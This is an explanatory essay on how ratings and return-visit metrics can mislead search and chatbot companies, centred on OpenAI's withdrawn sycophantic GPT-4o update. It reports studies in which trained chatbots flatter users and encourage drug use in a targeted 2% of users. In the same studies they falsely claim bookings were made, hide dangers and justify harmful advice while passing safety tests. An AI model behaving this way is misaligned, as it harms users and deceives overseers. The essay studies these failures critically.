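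Queries would look like a good proxy for return visits, and adding more experiments of the same size would only make the company more confident in that mistake. The company can use dummy comparisons, in which any difference is noise, to measure the noise and subtract it. This leaves (4.9 − 5.4) ÷ (10 − 9) = −0.5, the true figure. Bibaut and colleagues (2023) developed their methods to deal with this kind of bias.

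A company can also use software to combine several measures into one. Budylin and colleagues report that such learned combinations were far more sensitive in a large trial at Yandex. But software that optimizes only for sensitivity might give a large weight to the number of queries, because that number changes so readily when results are bad. The software needs data from some experiments with known outcomes to learn whether a rise or a fall is an improvement.

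Even a proxy with an excellent record may stop working once people start trying to raise it. Engineers mostly had other aims in the past experiments, so few of the changes they tested were designed to exploit the proxy's weak points. Thomas and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which used deep learning to recommend films that people would click on. The system predicted clicks well, but subscriber retention didn't improve.

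The most direct safeguard is to withhold every new feature from a small group of users for a long time. Thomas and colleagues cite groups that lasted six months at Facebook and a year at Pinterest. If a search company has launched 30 changes that each raised its success rate, people who got all 30 should come back more often than people who got none. If they don't, the changes have raised the company's score without improving its search engine, but the company has to wait a year to find this out.

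## Chatbots trained on user ratings and judged by return visits

Like search companies, chatbot companies can't see directly whether an answer helped, and they also track how often people come back. But they can use people's ratings to train the chatbot as well as to test it, so a flaw in the ratings can do more damage. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had liked in tests. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

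### The update that did well in tests

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers from people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

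For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also tried to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

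OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the company adds either new signal alone with a weight of 20%, the frank answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66, so engineers who tested each signal separately would see no problem. If it adds both at that weight, the primary signal's weight falls to 60% and the flattering answer wins, by 0.72 to 0.68.

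Before the launch, OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process didn't include a specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results. It chose to launch and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

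The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the company had just used to train the model. These ratings could have revealed a fault that users disliked. But if users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training produces more of it, and the extra flattery then raises the model's ratings in the test.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could tell that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

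### Return visits and the decision to launch

OpenAI's explanations leave out how often the test users came back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. The company had narrowed many versions of the update to a handful and tested them on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

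The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. Three employees told them the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it described.

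The version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update that employees called GG, had a similar fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG was probably also the control version in the A/B test. If so, the test compared two flattering chatbots, and people came back more often to the one that flattered them more.

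Unlike Bing's ranking bug, this episode fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, because OpenAI was deliberately raising a measure when that measure stopped reflecting the goal.

### From choosing a version to changing one

A launch metric can do harm on its own, as Gomes warned his colleagues at Google, but a company can only use it to choose among changes that people have already made. Someone had to design each box of related searches before Bing's results page could fill up with them. Similarly, a company that tests five versions of a chatbot can at worst pick the most flattering of the five.

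Training with a reward signal scores individual answers and updates the model many times. If a few answers happen to flatter the user and score slightly better, training makes such answers more common. The model then produces some that flatter even more, and the next round can reward those. The final model may flatter users in ways that no engineer suggested and that the original model almost never did.

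The size of this effect depends partly on how strongly people's ratings favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. They used a language model to score how much each answer agreed with the user, then checked whether people had preferred the answer that agreed more.

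| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These preferences are weak, and agreement is often right, as when a user says that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain. Agreement is worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, people in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

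Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, because its users vote on answers to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) predicts that this arrangement will produce more sycophantic models. Someone who asks a question based on a mistaken belief will probably still hold that belief when choosing between the answers, while a separate rater may not. The figures for Chatbot Arena fit this prediction, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for the figures to confirm it.

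### How training strengthens a weak preference

Shapira and colleagues also explain mathematically how training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Developers often convert people's choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer one answer to another with probability *p*, the difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

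In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a mistaken user earn one reward and all answers that correct the user earn another. The general result then reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^*β*

Here *β* is the strength of the training, or how far developers let the model move from its original behaviour to earn more reward. Suppose the original model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The table shows how often it agrees after training if people prefer agreement in 59% of comparisons, the overall figure for Chatbot Arena, or in 41%.

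| Strength of training (*β*) | People prefer agreement 59% of the time | People prefer agreement 41% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 15% |
| 5 | 61% | 4% |
| 10 | 90% | under 1% |

The raters in the middle column only mildly prefer flattery, choosing the frank answer two times out of five, yet strong training on their choices produces a model that nearly always agrees with the user. Strong training isn't the problem in itself, because it almost eliminates flattery when the raters prefer frankness, as in the last column. A real company would also use signals for accuracy, which should counteract the tendency to agree, as OpenAI's primary signal did.

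Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models, programs trained to predict people's preferences. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that accepted the mistake scored higher on average.

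The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The test used quiz questions with deliberate mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary conversations. It does support the idea that the same training can make a chatbot franker on one topic and more flattering on another.

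### Simulated users who rewarded harmful answers

People noticed the April update quickly because it flattered them about ordinary things. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a chatbot on user ratings could also produce worse behaviour that is harder to notice. For ethical and practical reasons, they used other language models to simulate the users who talked to the chatbot and rated its answers. After each round, they trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process with the updated version.

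The main chatbot, a small open model from Meta with prior safety training, behaved well in nearly all cases at the start. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim to have booked it, or discourage the trip |
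| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded harmful encouragement. Because this is unrealistic, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The chatbot still gave the other 98% appropriate advice, but it learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and gave them the harmful encouragement. The result held when the researchers removed the parts of the descriptions that portrayed these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

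No engineer would propose a chatbot that encourages one in fifty users to use drugs. An average rating would not reveal this behavior, because both the 2% who get bad advice and the 98% who get good advice are satisfied. A company could look at thousands of conversations without finding the problem.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. They mixed in examples of safe behaviour from other datasets, but harmful behaviour didn't fall by much even when these made up 75% of the training data. They also used another language model to remove conversations with harmful answers before training, which often helped, but not reliably. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the chatbot from claiming to have made bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to question whether people really wanted to travel. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the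 obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from the borderline conversations that remained.

Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often got no worse, even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting did so, the scores matched the original model's. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a company could have mistaken the training for a success. The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable check either, because the chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

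The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such answers, because Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to do so. They also concede that the advice setting was unrealistic. Their stronger claim is about what happens if a few people do reward such answers. They found similar harm with larger models from Google, and they cite an experiment with human evaluators in which training on feedback taught models to mislead people about factual and coding answers.

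### Whether people prefer the flattering answer

People seem to prefer flattery when they ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one version was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

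People who talked to the approving version said they were more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, or 13%. They also rated its answers higher for quality and trusted it more. But afterwards they were about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

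These answers come from a questionnaire after a single conversation, so they measure people's intentions rather than whether they came back. The comparison also exaggerates the appeal of flattery. Few companies would release a chatbot that condemns everyone, and the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the disapproving version was probably unfair to some people. A chatbot that listened first and then pointed out one mistake might have done nearly as well as the flattering one.

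The other two experiments partly address this objection. Participants imagined themselves in disputes where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, so the disapproving answer was at least close to what most people thought. Participants still preferred the approving answer. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which means many didn't recognise the flattery.

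### Why return visits can reward the fault

Bing used return visits as a safeguard because people who often get poor results eventually search elsewhere. This works, though slowly, because searchers can usually tell when a search has failed. For example, someone who looks up how to bleed a radiator will know if it is still cold. But a person who asks a chatbot whether they were right to skip a sister's wedding may never find out what a franker answer would have led to. If the chatbot takes their side, they leave satisfied and may come back the next time they quarrel with someone, which Bing's measure would count as a success.

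The search engine's users also had a reason to notice the fault, because bad results wasted their time. Any harm from a chatbot's flattery comes later, and often to someone who doesn't rate the conversation, such as the sister.

The reaction to the April update is evidence that this argument has limits. OpenAI's most vocal users complained almost immediately, and some made fun of the chatbot by asking it to judge absurd business ideas. If the novelty had worn off for everyone else, return visits might have fallen after a few weeks, as sessions per user did at Bing. OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to find out. The people who complained may also have been unusual, since those in the A/B test had liked the update.

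Events later that year suggest that the conflict can last longer than a few days. In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating, and experts they interviewed considered it safer. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Turley also wrote that competition was greater than ever, and people can miss a friendly tone without wanting false praise.

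Average use can also rise because the people whom the chatbot harms most use it more. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people use a chatbot on an average of 10 days a month, for a total of 10,000 days. After an update, 20 vulnerable people start using it every day, which adds 400 days in a 30-day month. The other 980 find it slightly annoying and use it on 9.7 days instead of 10, which removes 294. The average rises by about 1%, although 98% of users come back less often.

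OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The study doesn't establish whether heavy use made people unhappy or unhappy people used it more. Either way, heavy use is at least a reason to look more closely, because a company that counts every extra day of use as success would count some of its unhappiest users among those it serves best.

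### What OpenAI says it measures, and advertising

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Gomes might have written much the same about search. OpenAI also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. But the company said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

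That last inference is the weak point. A person may come back every morning because yesterday's answer solved a problem or because it was comforting. OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it distinguishes these reasons, or how it measures whether people did what they came to do.

OpenAI has since gained another reason to want people to return. On 9 February 2026, it began showing advertisements to some adults in the United States who use the free version of ChatGPT or a paid version called Go. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) later announced trials in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The company promises that advertisements won't influence the chatbot's answers. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that OpenAI has also committed to putting users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, and that it says it "does not optimize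 for time spent in ChatGPT".

PPC Land also quotes Altman as saying in November 2025 that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly". This is roughly what happened with Bing's ranking bug, when people clicked advertisements because the unpaid results had become worse. That effect would be weaker with flattery, because a flattered user thinks the answer was good and has no extra reason to click an advertisement beside it. The bug also increased use of Bing, which created more chances to show advertisements. That second effect fits a chatbot better. A promise not to maximise time spent covers part of this risk, but a company could keep that promise and still choose the version that brings people back on more days.

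### Using ratings without relying on them

If OpenAI stopped training on users' ratings, it would lose useful information. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a paid rater often can't tell whether an answer solved someone's problem. Users also caught the April fault after the company's tests had missed it.

Replacing human raters with software would not necessarily remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for using feedback from rules or other models instead of people, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such feedback can favour agreement too. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model with automated judges that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. When they picked values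 at random, the effect went in both directions, so careless instructions to the judge seem to be the main danger.

A company that continues to use human ratings can choose more carefully whose ratings to use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and separately checking the data from cases where the user is wrong. If raters reward agreement in those cases, the company can give their ratings less weight before training.

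A company could also ask for ratings later. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Someone who liked a chatbot's encouragement to resign might feel differently after a month without work. Delayed ratings should work well for advice that leads to a visible result, but less well for advice about quarrels. A person who never apologised, and is now surer that they were right, may still think the advice was excellent.

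Checking the outcome of a task avoids some of this. In the simulated booking setting, a user who can't see the booking system may reward a false claim that a booking was made, but a program that looks for the reservation wouldn't. A company would have to count every missing booking as a failure, even when the chatbot talked the user out of travelling, or the training would teach the chatbot to avoid difficult tasks. Many conversations, such as those about a quarrel or a bereavement, have no outcome that software can check.

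Another option is to limit how much any one signal can change the model. In the example of the business plan, the flattering answer scores higher only when the new signals carry more than a third of the total weight, so capping their combined weight at 20% would have kept the frank answer ahead. Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise limit, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In their simplest case, a penalty equal to the reward gap (about 0.36 when people prefer agreement 59% of the time) would hold the rate of agreement at its original 20%, however strong the training. This would stop training from making sycophancy worse, but it would not reduce the sycophancy already there. It also depends on software that can detect agreement with a false belief, and strong training may produce forms of flattery that the software misses.

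Tests before launch also need to resemble real use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, as a chatbot with memory might receive one. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. A company that tested only questions without a profile would have missed that increase.

OpenAI said after the April update that it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. This gives expert testers more power than they had in April. But a few specialists may dislike a tone that most people find helpful, and their feeling that something is off is harder to check than a number. Still, the testers in April were right despite the misleading numbers. Whether the new rule works will depend on what the company does when the experts object to a version that would help it meet a target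 for daily users.
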